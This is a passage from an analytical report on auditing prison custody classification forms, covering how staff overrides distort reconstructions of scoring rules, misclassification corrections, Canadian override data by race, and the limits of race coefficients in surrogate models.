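The forest does not include overrides, partly because only a handful of people had both classifications and both override decisions on file. Dhar and colleagues report that the rate of "override to a higher custody level" was 54 percent for Black people and 37 percent for others, and 27 percent for women and 45 percent for men. Among people with a high adjustment score, it was 75 percent for Black people and 58 percent for others.

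These are most likely percentages of people who had an override, so 54 percent would mean that when staff changed a Black prisoner's level, they raised it 54 percent of the time. The percentages cannot be of all prisoners, because the table's rows imply an overall rate of 43 or 44 percent, and nothing else suggests that staff raise the level of two prisoners in five. Harrison reported a rate of 7 percent in 2000 for overrides of every kind, and the logistic study found only 253 upward overrides at initial classification.

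The reported rates are shares of overrides, so they don't measure how often staff raise prisoners' levels. If staff overrode the levels of 100 of every 1,000 Black prisoners and 200 of every 1,000 others, these rates would mean that they raised the levels of 54 Black prisoners and 74 others. The other prisoners would be moved up more often, even though a smaller percentage of their overrides raised the level. The paper's conclusion that overrides are not independent of race may be right, but supporting it also requires the number of overrides in each group.

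The logistic study modelled upward overrides separately. Its inputs included whether someone's offence was on the department's list of "problematic" offences, mainly homicides and sex offences, and a count of histories such as drug use, escapes, assaults and suicidal thoughts. The study had no data on gang membership, an obvious reason for an override, because the department no longer collects it.

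At initial classification, the only statistically significant demographic difference was between men and women. In the yearly model, which had 2,797 upward overrides, Black and Hispanic people were significantly more likely to be moved up, as were people under 25 and over 45. The lack of a significant race effect among the 253 cases at initial classification is therefore weak evidence that race had no effect there. The models were also poor at identifying people whose level staff had raised, and the researchers could not tell which overrides were mandatory. They call their conclusions about overrides less conclusive for this reason.

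### The simulations

Dhar and colleagues also tested how easily small changes to a person's record would alter the predicted level. They regard frequent changes in the level as a sign that the PACT is arbitrary.

The first experiment created artificial people at each level by taking each characteristic from a different, randomly chosen person at that level. The forest moved almost all of them to another level. But a perfectly consistent form can fail this test too. On the three-item form with cutpoints at 5 and 7, the middle level consists of people under 25 who have either a prior term or a violent offence, but not both. If the two kinds are equally common, then after mixing, a quarter of the artificial people have all three facts and score high, and a quarter have only youth and score low, so half change level. Mixing can also create impossible people, such as someone both married and widowed.

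The researchers repeated this separately by race and found that artificial Black people ended up only at levels 2 and 3, while artificial white people went to every level. They suggest that Black prisoners' levels are too high. A second version, which changed only one characteristic per person, suggested the opposite, since Black people below level 5 were more likely than white people to stay at the same level or move up. This version is more informative, as the researchers say, because it leaves most of each record unchanged.

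A sensitivity test raised and lowered the four most important variables by 10 percent. Changing the prior record score had almost no effect, which was nearly inevitable because a tree splits between values that occur in the data, for instance at 2.5 for a variable that goes from 2 to 3. Raising a score of 2 by 10 percent gives 2.2, which is still on the same side of the split. Only large values change enough to cross a split, which is probably why gravity, on its 15-point scale, had the clearest effect. Raising gravity by 10 percent increased the average level of people at level 2 by 22 percent.

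The researchers also applied the yearly model eight times in a row to 100 Black and 100 white people at each starting level, updating only their age and previous level. Black people who started at level 2 changed by 0.034 levels per year on average, compared with 0.003 for white people, which the researchers describe as ten times faster. Over 100 people and eight rounds, this is about 27 steps for Black people and two for white people, too few for a reliable ratio. Among people who started at level 3, white people moved slightly more. The simulation also held disciplinary reports fixed, although real prisoners gain and lose them and they were the most important variable in the model. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

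In the last test, changing only race, sex or age group flipped the predicted custody level between high and low for 107 of 500 people (21.4 percent). The test used a simpler model than the forest or the logistic regression, one that gives each person the most common level among the people most similar to them. Race is one of its inputs, coded as 0 for Black, 1 for Hispanic and 2 for white, so the model counts a Black person as more similar to a Hispanic person than to a white one. The result therefore shows that this model's predictions depend on the traits tested. On the real form, changing race alone would add no points, while changing age could properly change the level.

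*Algorithmic Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Dhar, 2022), a thesis from the same project, also concludes that the tool is arbitrary and unfair by age, gender and race, but it is not independent confirmation. The researchers have published their code but not the prisoners' records, which are sensitive and not anonymised, so another team would need its own data from the department to repeat the work.

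## What do discretionary overrides do to the reconstruction?

The harm overrides do to a reconstruction from final levels depends on why staff made them. An administrative override follows a written policy, so an auditor who has the policy can build it into the model, but a discretionary override may rest on something nobody wrote down.

A person reaches a final level in up to three steps:

$$M = \min(\max(L, a),\ b), \qquad F = M + D$$

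$L$ is the scored level, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest levels that policy allows for this person. $M$ is the level after any administrative override, $D$ is the number of levels that staff add or subtract on their own judgement, and $F$ is the final level. For most people, policy sets no special limits and $D$ is zero.

The Oklahoma Department of Corrections prints these steps on its form. Staff enter the level that the points indicate, tick any mandatory overrides, then any discretionary ones, and recommend a level. Up to four people, from the case manager to the head of the facility, can then agree or change the level and give a reason. The form lists "circumstances of the offense" and "time left to serve" as reasons both for raising someone's level and for lowering it, so an auditor who knew only that one of these reasons was given would not know whether the override raised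 or lowered the level.

### What administrative overrides hide

Several facts, including a life sentence, rule out minimum custody in Oklahoma. Without an override, a person in medium custody has a total of 11 to 17 points. A person serving life in medium custody could have any total up to 17, because the policy would keep them there even with no points. Their record therefore gives the auditor only an upper limit on the total. An auditor who doesn't know the policy would also wrongly infer a lower limit of 11.

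One of Oklahoma's mandatory overrides depends on an item the form already scores. Anyone with 7 or more escape points must be in medium custody or higher. Someone with 7 escape points and no others scores in the minimum range, but the policy puts them in medium. An auditor who knew the cutpoints but not the policy would conclude that the escape was worth at least 11 points.

An auditor can catch this mistake at the upper cutpoint if the file includes people with 7 to 10 other points. If the escape were worth 11 points, anyone with 7 or more other points would total at least 18 and go to maximum. But people with 7 to 10 other points stay in medium, unless they qualify for maximum by the form's second route, because a floor raises only the levels below it, while points count at every cutpoint.

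A form with two levels offers no such check. In Massachusetts, the rule for women with more than five years left to serve means their level can't be used to infer their points.

### When staff use their own judgement

On the three-item form with weights of 4, 3 and 2 and a cutpoint of 5, someone whose only "yes" is the violent offence scores 4 and is rated low. If staff raise 40 percent of these people to high, most remain low, so an auditor who takes the majority decision for each profile recovers the right rule.

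If staff raise 60 percent of the cases, most end up at the high level. Weights of 5, 3 and 2 then reproduce the majority decision for all eight profiles. Nothing in the records contradicts these weights, so the auditor has no warning that one of them includes a staff habit.

Now suppose staff raise 60 percent of the Black people with this profile and 20 percent of the white people. An auditor who includes race as an item will find that the form's real points, plus one point for being Black, reproduce every majority decision. No set of weights can do this if race gets zero points. The auditor would correctly report that Black people with the same answers end up at a higher level, but would wrongly blame the form instead of the staff.

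Leaving race out can work better if the aim is only to recover the form. If a profile has equal numbers of Black and white people, staff raise 40 percent of them overall, and the majority decision is right. But in a prison where more than 75 percent of the people with that profile are Black, the majority decision is wrong again. The same form could therefore look different in two prisons, even if staff treated each group the same way in both prisons.

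### Constant error rates

Econometricians have studied a similar problem in surveys, where people's recorded answers may be wrong. The classic treatment is by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*. They assume two error rates that are the same for everybody. In the prison case, $\alpha_0$ is the chance that someone who scored low is recorded as high, and $\alpha_1$ is the chance that someone who scored high is recorded as low. The share of people with answers $x$ who are recorded as high is then

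$$P(\text{recorded high} \mid x) = \alpha_0 + (1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1)\,G(x)$$

where $G(x)$ is the chance that the form itself puts someone with those answers at the high level.

If the file contains every answer, $G(x)$ is either 0 or 1, because the form has no randomness. With error rates of 5 percent for low scores and 10 percent for high scores, 5 percent of people in every low-scoring profile are recorded as high, and 90 percent in every high-scoring one. The profiles therefore form two clusters, and the auditor can read the error rates off them without knowing the rates in advance. This works even when staff change most of the ratings on one side. With rates of 60 and 10 percent, the clusters are at 60 and 90 percent, and the auditor can still tell them apart, although the majority decision is "high" for every profile.

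The method requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, both clusters are at the same percentage and the decisions carry no information about the rule. If they add up to more than 1, profiles that score high are recorded as high less often than profiles that score low. Clusters at 5 and 90 percent could also come from a form with the levels reversed and staff who overturn it 90 or 95 percent of the time. Requiring a sum below 1 rules this out, which is reasonable for any prison where staff mostly follow the form.

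Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, explain that constant error rates shrink every input's effect in an ordinary regression by the same factor, $1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1$, which is 0.85 for rates of 5 and 10 percent. The effects therefore keep their signs and relative sizes. This holds exactly for a linear model but only approximately for a probit fitted to the recorded outcomes.

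### Unknown error rates and missing items

The two clusters depend on having every answer that the form scores. If an item is missing, people with the same recorded answers can have different scored levels, and $G(x)$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best an auditor can then do is find the rule that gives each set of recorded answers its most likely scored level, called the Bayes classifier.

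Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, prove that this is generally impossible if the auditor doesn't know the error rates, even when those rates are the same for everyone. By the formula above, people with answers $x$ probably scored high if their recorded share is above the midpoint between $\alpha_0$ and $1-\alpha_1$. Suppose the recorded shares range from 30 to 70 percent across the profiles. If staff raise 30 percent of low scorers and lower nobody, the midpoint is 65 percent. If they lower 30 percent of high scorers and raise nobody, it is 35 percent. The records are consistent with both cases, but people in a profile with a recorded share of 50 percent probably scored low in the first case and high in the second.

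Knowing how many people truly scored high doesn't usually remove the ambiguity. Bakshi and Maity prove an exception for two scored levels that are equally common. The dividing line is then at the overall share of people recorded as high, which the auditor can see. But the auditor can't check from the recorded levels alone whether the two scored levels are equally common, and there is no exception with three or more levels.

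This result is much less of a threat when the form is error-free and the file is complete. When the shares are 5 and 90 percent, any error rates consistent with the data put the dividing line between 45 and 53 percent, and no profile's share falls in that range. The Pennsylvania data, with a missing item and rough stand-ins, are closer to the difficult case.

### Error rates below one half

Another approach lets error rates differ between profiles, as long as none exceeds a limit below 50 percent. Computer scientists call this bounded noise or Massart noise.

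Under this limit, as under Manski's assumption about hunches, the majority decision for each profile matches the scored level, given a complete file and unlimited data. The limit also indicates how many people the auditor needs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the majority decision among $n$ people is wrong is at most

$$e^{-2n(1/2-\eta)^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the highest possible error rate. If $\eta$ is 30 percent, 58 people with the same answers are enough for 99 percent confidence. If it is 45 percent, the auditor needs 922. Few profiles in a file of 14,000 people will have that many.

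The calculation also assumes that staff decide each case independently. If one supervisor routinely raises everyone with a certain kind of offence, 58 cases from that supervisor's prison may provide little more information than one. A low override rate for the whole system doesn't guarantee a low rate for each profile. Staff could override 7 percent of all cases, the figure Harrison gave for Pennsylvania, and still override nearly everyone in a rare profile.

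### Errors that depend on the person

Meyer and Mittag tested what happens when the constant-rate assumption is wrong. They studied who receives food stamps, using US surveys matched to administrative records from Illinois and Maryland, so they knew which survey answers were false. People who gave false answers differed from others in the traits the model used. In every such case they examined, corrections that assumed constant error rates made the estimates worse than no correction. Methods that let errors depend on people's traits did well, but only with an accurate model of the errors or matched records to learn one from.

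An auditor who sees only final custody levels may not be able to tell how staff overrides changed them. Suppose 40 percent of the people with some profile are in high custody. They may have scored low and had staff raise 40 percent of them, or scored high and had staff lower 60 percent. If override rates were the same for every profile, the auditor could work them out from the other profiles and tell which happened. If staff were known to override fewer than 50 percent of scores for any profile, that would rule out the second explanation. If override rates vary with race or between prisons and have no such limit, both explanations remain possible for each group in each prison.

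A correction could in principle let the error rates vary with each person's characteristics, but this would require knowing the rates for every possible input (Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama, 2021, *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*). An auditor could learn these rates only from records that include the scored level, and such records would make most of the correction unnecessary.

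### Bounds on a gap between groups

Even without a model of the errors, an auditor can sometimes say something about the scored levels. Suppose 50 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B end up in high custody, a gap of 15 points. For each group,

$$\text{share that scored high} = \text{share in high custody} - u + d$$

where $u$ is the share of the group that overrides moved up into high custody and $d$ is the share that they moved down out of it. Only moves across the line count. Raising someone from level 2 to level 3 makes no difference here if high custody starts at level 4.

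Suppose the auditor knows that overrides moved at most 10 percent of each group across the line. Then between 40 and 60 percent of group A scored high, and between 25 and 45 percent of group B. The gap, A minus B, could be anywhere from −5 points (40 − 45) to 35 points (60 − 25). The table shows how further assumptions narrow this range.

| Assumption about overrides | Group A scored high (%) | Group B scored high (%) | Gap in scored levels (points) |
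|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% moved, in either direction | 40 to 60 | 25 to 45 | −5 to 35 |
| At most 10% moved, all up | 40 to 50 | 25 to 35 | 5 to 25 |
| At most 10% moved, all down | 50 to 60 | 35 to 45 | 5 to 25 |
| Staff raise 5% of low scorers and lower 10% of high scorers in both groups | 53 | 35 | 18 |

At −5, group B scored high more often than group A, and staff reversed the order by raising people in A and lowering people in B. At 35, staff hid more than half of the gap the form produced. If overrides go in only one direction, these extremes are impossible and group A must have scored high more often. The last row gives a single answer only because it assumes staff treat both groups the same way, and whether they do may be what the auditor wants to find out.

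If two groups' rates of high-risk decisions differ by 15 points, the auditor can tell which group the tool scored high more often as long as overrides moved less than 7.5 percent of each group across the cutoff. If all the overrides went in the same direction, the limit is 15 percent of each group.

The limit has to apply to each group separately. If group B is a fifth of the prison population, an overall override rate of 7 percent could mean that staff override 35 percent of group B and nobody else.

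### A system that records both levels

Canada's federal prison service publishes its scoring form, the Custody Rating Scale, and records both the scored and the final security level. *Concordance Between the Custody Rating Scale (CRS) and Offender Security Level (OSL)* (McKendy, Woodard and Keown, 2023) compares the two levels for 23,007 men who entered federal custody on a new sentence between April 2013 and March 2019.

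The scale adds up two totals. Five items, such as past incidents in custody, make up "institutional adjustment", and seven items, such as the severity of the offence, make up "security risk". A man scores minimum if his adjustment total is at most 85 and his risk total is at most 63. He scores maximum if his adjustment total is at least 95 or his risk total is at least 134, and medium otherwise. As with Utah's form for men, a reconstruction based on a single total would fail even without overrides.

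A man's age at his first federal admission can decide which level he scores. Suppose he has a serious offence (36 points), a sentence of under four years (5 points) and no other security risk points except those for age. If he was 28, he gets 21 points for age, which makes a total of 62, and he scores minimum. If he was 27, he gets 24 points, which makes 65, and he scores medium. Of the men McKendy and colleagues studied, 81 percent of Black men and 76 percent of Indigenous men had some points for age, compared with 58 percent of white men.

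Staff kept 74 percent of the men at their scored level, raised 12 percent and lowered 14 percent. These override rates are high, so the data are a good test of the remedies above. An auditor could hide the scored levels, estimate them from the final levels, and then compare the estimates with the actual scored levels.

An auditor who assumes constant error rates can use the averages for all 23,007 men. For example, staff left 63 percent of men who scored minimum at that level and moved 14 percent of men who scored medium down to minimum. Yoshida and colleagues describe the general method for using such rates to work back from recorded levels to true ones. The table below compares the resulting estimates with what an outsider would see and the true figures, as percentages of each group.

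| | White | Indigenous | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: final level | 32 | 18 | 19 |
| Minimum: estimated scored level | 39 | 13 | 17 |
| Minimum: actual scored level | 38 | 19 | 18 |
| Maximum: final level | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Maximum: estimated scored level | 11 | 19 | 28 |
| Maximum: actual scored level | 11 | 21 | 24 |

The estimates are very good for white men, who are 55 percent of the sample and so largely determine the averages. For Indigenous men, the corrected estimate is that 13 percent scored minimum, when 19 percent did. The uncorrected figure of 18 percent was much closer. Staff moved fewer Indigenous men down from medium to minimum than the averages predict, and the correction wrongly counts this as a difference in their scores. An auditor who trusted it would report that the share scoring minimum was 26 points higher for white men than for Indigenous men, when the real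 difference was 19 points.

The correction helps elsewhere in the table, such as for Indigenous men at maximum. But an auditor without the scored levels could not tell the good estimates from the bad ones.

Majority decisions are a worse guide to the scale for another group in the same study, 6,240 men who returned to custody after the authorities revoked their release. Staff raised 69 percent of those who scored minimum and lowered 62 percent of those who scored maximum. Most men at each of these two levels ended up in medium, so an auditor who relied on majority decisions would probably reconstruct a rule that puts nearly everyone there. McKendy and colleagues suggest that staff depart from the scale more often for returning men because they already know how these men behaved in prison and in the community.

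An auditor can also go wrong by treating the average override rate as a limit for every group. Overrides moved about 7 percent of the newly sentenced men into or out of maximum security. Among Indigenous men, 12 percent were finally placed there, so an auditor who assumed that overrides moved at most 7 percent of any group would conclude that at most 19 percent had scored maximum, when 21 percent had.

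### Did Canadian overrides widen the gap?

Two official reports seem to give opposite answers. McKendy and colleagues found that Indigenous and Black men were less likely than white men to have their level raised and more likely to have it lowered, and concluded that professional judgement reduced racial differences. The Auditor General of Canada's *Systemic Barriers* (2022), covering admissions from April 2018 to December 2021, found that staff had overridden 30 percent of the scale's results, raising the level in almost half of those cases, and that these overrides disadvantaged Indigenous people.

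| Auditor General's finding | Indigenous (%) | Non-Indigenous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Men who scored minimum and whose level staff raised | 46 | 33 |
| Women who scored minimum and whose level staff raised | 53 | 27 |
| People who scored medium and whose level staff lowered | 10 | 19 |

Much of the disagreement with the audit comes from the choice of denominator. McKendy and colleagues divided the number of men whose level was raised by all admissions, and found rates of 8 percent for Indigenous men and 15 percent for white men. But 95 percent of the upward overrides in their data started from minimum, and only 19 percent of Indigenous men scored minimum, compared with 38 percent of white men. Among men who scored minimum, about 40 percent of Indigenous men and 38 percent of white men were raised, so the apparent leniency toward Indigenous men disappears. The remaining difference from the audit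 may come from the later period, or from the audit's comparison group, which includes everyone who isn't Indigenous.

The same applies to lowered levels. Indigenous men scored maximum more often, and staff lowered the level of 41 percent of all men who scored maximum, so a larger share of Indigenous men had their level lowered overall. The audit looked at people who scored medium, and among them the pattern was reversed.

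Scored levels already differed a great deal by race, and whether staff overrides narrowed or widened the difference depends on the measure. The gap between the shares of Black and white men at maximum fell from 13 percentage points in scored levels to 10 in final levels, but the ratio of those shares rose from about 2.2 to about 2.4. Some of that rise could be rounding because the percentages are small. The audit reports that most overrides for Black men and women lowered their level.

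For Indigenous men, the gap at minimum narrowed from 19 percentage points to 14, largely because of arithmetic. If staff raise about four in ten of the men who scored minimum in each group, the group with more men at minimum loses more percentage points. The gap can therefore narrow even when staff treat Indigenous men no more favourably than other men with the same scored level.

### What staff respond to

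McKendy and colleagues report that the men whom staff raised from minimum to medium were more likely than those left at minimum to have a high rating for "dynamic need" (67 percent against 23 percent). The prison service gives this rating when men enter custody, and it covers problems such as substance abuse that its programmes could address. The raised men were also more likely to have a low rating for taking responsibility for their actions (28 percent against 11 percent). Final levels matched these ratings more closely than scored levels did, which McKendy and colleagues see as a sign that staff use their judgement well.

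This evidence is weaker than it looks because the ratings come from the same intake process as the final level, so an officer's general impression of a man could influence both. A better test would be whether the men whom staff raised to a higher level went on to have more incidents than men with similar scores whom staff left alone, though the stricter conditions at higher levels could also affect their behaviour.

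These ratings also show how overrides can vary with race even if staff do not consider race. Among all newly sentenced men, 76 percent of Indigenous men had a high need rating, compared with 62 percent of white men. Staff who respond to need could therefore raise the classifications of a larger share of Indigenous men. An auditor without the ratings would see an unexplained effect of race and could not distinguish it from bias. Having the ratings would not entirely settle the question, because they could be biased too.

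Override rates also vary by region. Staff raised the classifications of 18 percent of newly sentenced men in Quebec and 7 percent in the Atlantic region, and lowered those of 20 percent in the Pacific region and 10 percent in Quebec. Some of the variation may reflect differences between the men, and McKendy and colleagues did not investigate the causes. An auditor who pooled the regions would treat the effect of location as random error, although on these figures location may be one of the most predictable influences on an override.

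Written reasons don't always explain a decision. The Montana Department of Corrections' *Offender Classification System* (1997) requires a "specific, well-documented rationale" for overrides and tells staff to monitor them for abuse. Canada requires staff to consider Indigenous people's social history, such as the effects of dispossession, and the law allows this to lower someone's security level but never to raise it. The Auditor General of Canada examined 20 files in which staff had raised an Indigenous person above the scored level. Staff cited security risk in their notes but never recorded considering whether culturally appropriate options could reduce that risk. The Auditor General told members of parliament that the lack of documentation doesn't prove staff never considered those options.

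According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Systemic Barriers* (2023), the prison service responded that each region would report how often, and why, staff overrode Indigenous people's initial classification. The committee asked for an analysis of those reasons by the end of 2023. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Actuarial Tools and Professional Judgement in Offender Security Level Decisions* (2024) found that 73 percent of the final levels assigned at initial classification between April 2018 and March 2023 matched the scale, with yearly figures of 72 or 73 percent. Staff chose a higher level than the scale in 11 percent of cases and a lower one in 17 percent. These figures are not broken down by race, and only the last ten months came after the audit, so they are little help in judging the audit's effect.

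The audit also criticized the service for never testing the scale on Black prisoners. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Validation of the Custody Rating Scale for Black Men Offenders* (2023) later found that the scale does predict outcomes for Black men. That supports the scored level as a measure of risk, but staff can still unevenly override a scale that predicts well for a group.

Staff decisions after intake can add to a gap between groups. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Examining Time to Security Reclassification for Black Offenders* found that white men were more likely than Black men to have their security level lowered, and sooner. A snapshot of everyone in prison on one date, like the Pennsylvania file, mixes the effects of these later decisions with those of the original score. Staff follow the scales more closely at some of these reviews than at others. They kept 79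 percent of men at the level the reclassification scale indicated, but only 69 percent of women at the level indicated by a separate women's scale, so an auditor could expect more trouble recovering the women's scale from final levels, even though the same prison service uses both.

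## What can an audit say about racial disparity without the weights?

An auditor can measure a racial gap in final custody levels without the weights. Explaining the gap requires more evidence, and showing that the department could have avoided it requires still more. The table lists four claims an auditor might make, starting with the easiest to support.

| Claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
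| Final levels differ by race | Each person's race and final level |
| The gap arises in the score, or in the overrides | The scored level as well |
| A particular item causes the gap | The answers to the items as well, and the item's weight or bounds on it |
| A less disparate rule would work as well | The rule, and records of how people behaved afterwards |

### How large the gap is

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) adapts a rule of thumb for judging gaps between groups from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. A **disparate impact** is a markedly worse result for one group from a rule that is neutral on its face. Under the adapted rule, a process has a disparate impact if the group's success rate is at most 80 percent of the majority's.

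In hiring, success means getting the job, but in a prison the auditor has to choose which custody levels count as success, and that choice can determine the result. In the Pennsylvania file, 56 percent of Black prisoners and 28 percent of others were above level 3, so 44 and 72 percent avoided high custody. The ratio of those shares is 0.61, well below the line. In Canada, staff's final decisions placed 17 percent of newly sentenced Black men and 7 percent of white men in maximum security. Black men were placed there about 2.4 times as often, but the shares who avoided it were 83 and 93 percent, a ratio of 0.89, which passes.

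When a bad outcome is rare, nearly everyone in both groups avoids it, so the ratio of the groups' success rates stays close to 1 even if one group suffers the outcome far more often. An auditor should therefore publish the percentage of each group placed at every level. Group size matters too, because the 80 percent rule, as Feldman and colleagues define it, does not account for chance. In a group of ten, moving one person to a different level can change the rate by ten percentage points.

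### Score or override

An auditor who has both levels for everyone can compare the gap before overrides with the gap after them, but subtracting one gap from the other can understate what staff did. Suppose a prison system has 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored high | 600 | 400 |
| Scored high, and staff lowered them | 60 (10% of high scorers) | 80 (20%) |
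| Scored low, and staff raised them | 40 (10% of low scorers) | 30 (5%) |
| Finally high | 580 | 350 |

The gap is 20 percentage points in the scores and 23 in the final levels, but unequal overrides account for more than the 3-point difference. Using the same override rates for both groups would have narrowed the gap, because group A has more high scorers for staff to lower and fewer low scorers for them to raise. If staff had used group B's rates for everyone, 500 people in group A would have ended up at a high level and the gap would have been 15 points, so unequal overrides account for 8 of the 23 points. If staff had used group A's rates for everyone, the gap would have been 16 points, so unequal overrides account for 7. Neither baseline is more correct, so the auditor should report both.

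Unequal override rates still don't prove that staff treated similar people differently. Staff may be more willing to raise the custody level of someone at the top of the medium-custody score range than of someone at the bottom, and Black prisoners in medium custody may more often score near the top. To rule this out, the auditor needs each prisoner's total score, which a department could release without the weights. The auditor also needs to know which overrides were mandatory, since a policy about long sentences can raise one group's custody level more often without any decision by staff.

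An auditor who has only final levels can bound the racial gap in scored levels, given a limit on how many people's levels were changed by overrides in each group.

### Blaming an item

An item causes a gap if changing how the form treats that item would make the gap smaller. Whether the auditor needs the weights to show this depends on which change is meant.

Take the three-item form with cutpoints at 5 and 7, which gives points for a violent offence, a prior term and being under 25. Four sets of weights fit perfect records of its decisions. Suppose the two groups have these answers:

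| Items with a "yes" | Level | Group A (%) | Group B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | Low | 60 | 75 |
| Prior term, under 25 | Middle | 10 | 5 |
| Violent offence, under 25 | Middle | 5 | 5 |
| Violent offence, prior term | High | 20 | 10 |
| All three | High | 5 | 5 |

In group A, 40 percent are at the middle level or above, compared with 25 percent in group B, a gap of 15 points. If the department deleted the prior-term item, someone with a violent offence and a prior term would get the low level that someone with only a violent offence gets now. Someone with all three facts would get the middle level. In each group, 10 percent would then be at the middle level or above, and the gap would disappear. The auditor can work this out from the recorded levels alone, because deleting the item gives a person the same total as answering "no" to it, and the file contains people who answered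 "no".

If the department instead cut the prior term by one point, the answer would depend on weights that the records don't reveal.

| Weights that fit (violent offence, prior term, under 25) | Gap after cutting the prior term by one point |
|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 10 points |
| 3, 4, 2 | 15 points |
| 4, 4, 1 | 10 points |
| 4, 4, 2 | 15 points |

If the weights are 4, 3 and 2 points, the one-point cut takes people under 25 with a prior term from 5 points to 4, which moves them to the low level. Group A has more of these people, so the gap would fall to 10 points. If the weights are 4, 4 and 2, the same people drop from 6 points to 5 and keep their current level, so the gap would not change. The auditor cannot tell which of these would happen. If the file lacked some of these profiles, even the effect of deleting the item would be uncertain.

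Auditors also can't divide a gap among items by deleting them one at a time. Deleting the prior-term item removes all 15 points of the gap. Deleting only the violent-offence item leaves 15 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B at the middle level or above, which removes 10 points. These reductions add up to 25 points, more than the whole gap, because someone with a violent offence and a prior term needs the points from both to reach the high level, so deleting either item keeps them below it.

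Knowing an item's exact weight would not explain why racial groups differ on it. For example, staff may write up one group more readily than the other.

### A less disparate rule that works as well

The last claim is the hardest to support, because the auditor has to show what would have happened under a form that nobody used. The usual method is to score everyone in the file with the alternative form and put the same number of people in high custody as before. The auditor then compares the gap between the groups under each form, and how many people who later had serious misconduct each form placed in high custody.

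If the alternative is a completely new form, the auditor can compare it with the recorded scored levels without the old weights. But a department is more likely to accept an amendment, such as dropping one item or moving a cutpoint, and the auditor needs the rule to predict the effect of most amendments.

The misconduct records are also a problem because they show how people behaved at the custody level where they were held. A man in close custody may have assaulted nobody because staff watched him closely, and the alternative form would then appear to move him safely to a lower level. A man in minimum custody may have broken rules that nobody saw. The reports also depend on which prisoners staff choose to write up, so an alternative that predicts reports well could have the same bias as the staff.

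Whether a form "works as well" also depends on its purpose, and outcome data can't settle which purpose should count. Pennsylvania's department chose to score offence severity and time left to serve as a matter of policy, although neither did much to predict misconduct. If those items widen the racial gap, dropping them would probably narrow it with little loss of predictive accuracy, but the form would work worse by the department's own standard.

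### Why a race coefficient does not show that a tool uses race

Without the weights, auditors often fit a surrogate model with race as one of its inputs. A large coefficient on race, even after the model adjusts for the other inputs, does not show that the tool gives points for race, as the following example illustrates.

Suppose a hidden rule puts people at the high level if they have a certain trait, such as a serious earlier conviction, and at the low level if they don't. Nothing else matters. In group A, 60 percent have the trait, and in group B, 30 percent. The auditor can't see the trait, only a proxy for it that is right 80 percent of the time in both groups. Out of 1,000 people in each group, the auditor would see this:

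| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the proxy | 560 | 380 |
| Of these, at the high level | 480 (86%) | 240 (63%) |
| People without the proxy | 440 | 620 |
| Of these, at the high level | 120 (27%) | 60 (10%) |

Among people who look the same to the auditor, those in group A are much more likely to be at the high level. Among people with the proxy, the odds of being at the high level are 480 to 80 in group A and 240 to 140 in group B, an odds ratio of 3.5. Among people without the proxy, the odds are 120 to 320 and 60 to 560, again a ratio of 3.5. A logistic regression on the proxy and group would fit these figures exactly and give an odds ratio of 3.5 for group, even though the rule doesn't use group.

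This happens because the proxy is sometimes wrong, and group membership helps predict when. Among people who lack the proxy, those in group A are more likely to have the trait than those in group B, because the trait is more common in group A. Before the auditor looks at the proxy, the odds of having the trait are 60 to 40 in group A and 30 to 70 in group B, so the odds in group A are 3.5 times those in group B. Having the proxy multiplies the odds by 4 (80 divided by 20) in both groups, and lacking it divides them by 4, so the ratio between the groups stays at 3.5.

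Several of the usual checks fail here. More data doesn't help, because the estimate just converges on 3.5. Adding a second proxy with errors of its own doesn't help either, because it also multiplies the odds by the same amount in both groups. The coefficient in this example stays exactly the same as controls are added, even though the only factor that matters is missing, so analysts would be wrong to treat its stability as a sign that nothing important is missing, as they often do.

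A better proxy doesn't shrink the odds ratio. If the proxy were right 99 percent of the time, 99.3 percent of people with it in group A would be at the high level, compared with 97.7 percent in group B. The groups would differ by only 1.6 percentage points, but the odds ratio would still be 3.5. Only a perfect proxy would remove the gap in odds. An auditor should therefore report the percentages beside any odds ratio.

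This result depends on the proxy being equally accurate for both groups. If court records are less complete for one group, the coefficient can grow, shrink or change sign.

The Pennsylvania researchers were in a similar position, since they used stand-ins for some items and lacked others. If Black and white prisoners differ in their real answers to those items, one would expect a race coefficient even if the form has no race item.

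Without the weights, an audit can look for a racial disparity that the listed items don't explain by comparing people whose answers, as staff entered them, are identical on every item. If the form is additive, these people must have the same scored level. A single pair with different levels could result from a clerical error or a revision of the form between the two dates. But if there were many such pairs from the same period, and the Black prisoner had the higher level in most of them, something linked to race and missing from the list of items would be affecting the score.

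### Why a zero coefficient does not clear a tool

If the auditor in the example gets the true trait, the model now predicts every level from it, and the coefficient for group is zero. 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B are still at the high level. The coefficient measures whether group makes a difference among people with the same answers, so it can't detect a gap that comes from the answers themselves. If the trait has little to do with behaviour in prison, the rule may be hard to justify even with a zero coefficient.

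An audit can also find a coefficient of zero when the rule does use race. Suppose the shares are reversed, so that 30 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B have the trait, and the tool also rates three in seven of the people in group A without the trait as high because of their group. Those people make up 30 percent of group A, so 60 percent of each group is rated high. An auditor with no proxy for the trait would find no difference between the groups and a coefficient of exactly zero.

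Other inputs can absorb the effect of race. If the surrogate includes the prisoner's home neighbourhood, and the tool's designers used neighbourhood as a substitute for race, the whole racial disparity may appear as an effect of neighbourhood. If it includes disciplinary reports, and staff write these unevenly by race, adjusting for the reports removes the effect the auditor is looking for. Before fitting the surrogate, the auditor has to decide which inputs are fair reasons for a higher level, and cannot settle this with a statistical test.

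### Testing the inputs instead of the rule

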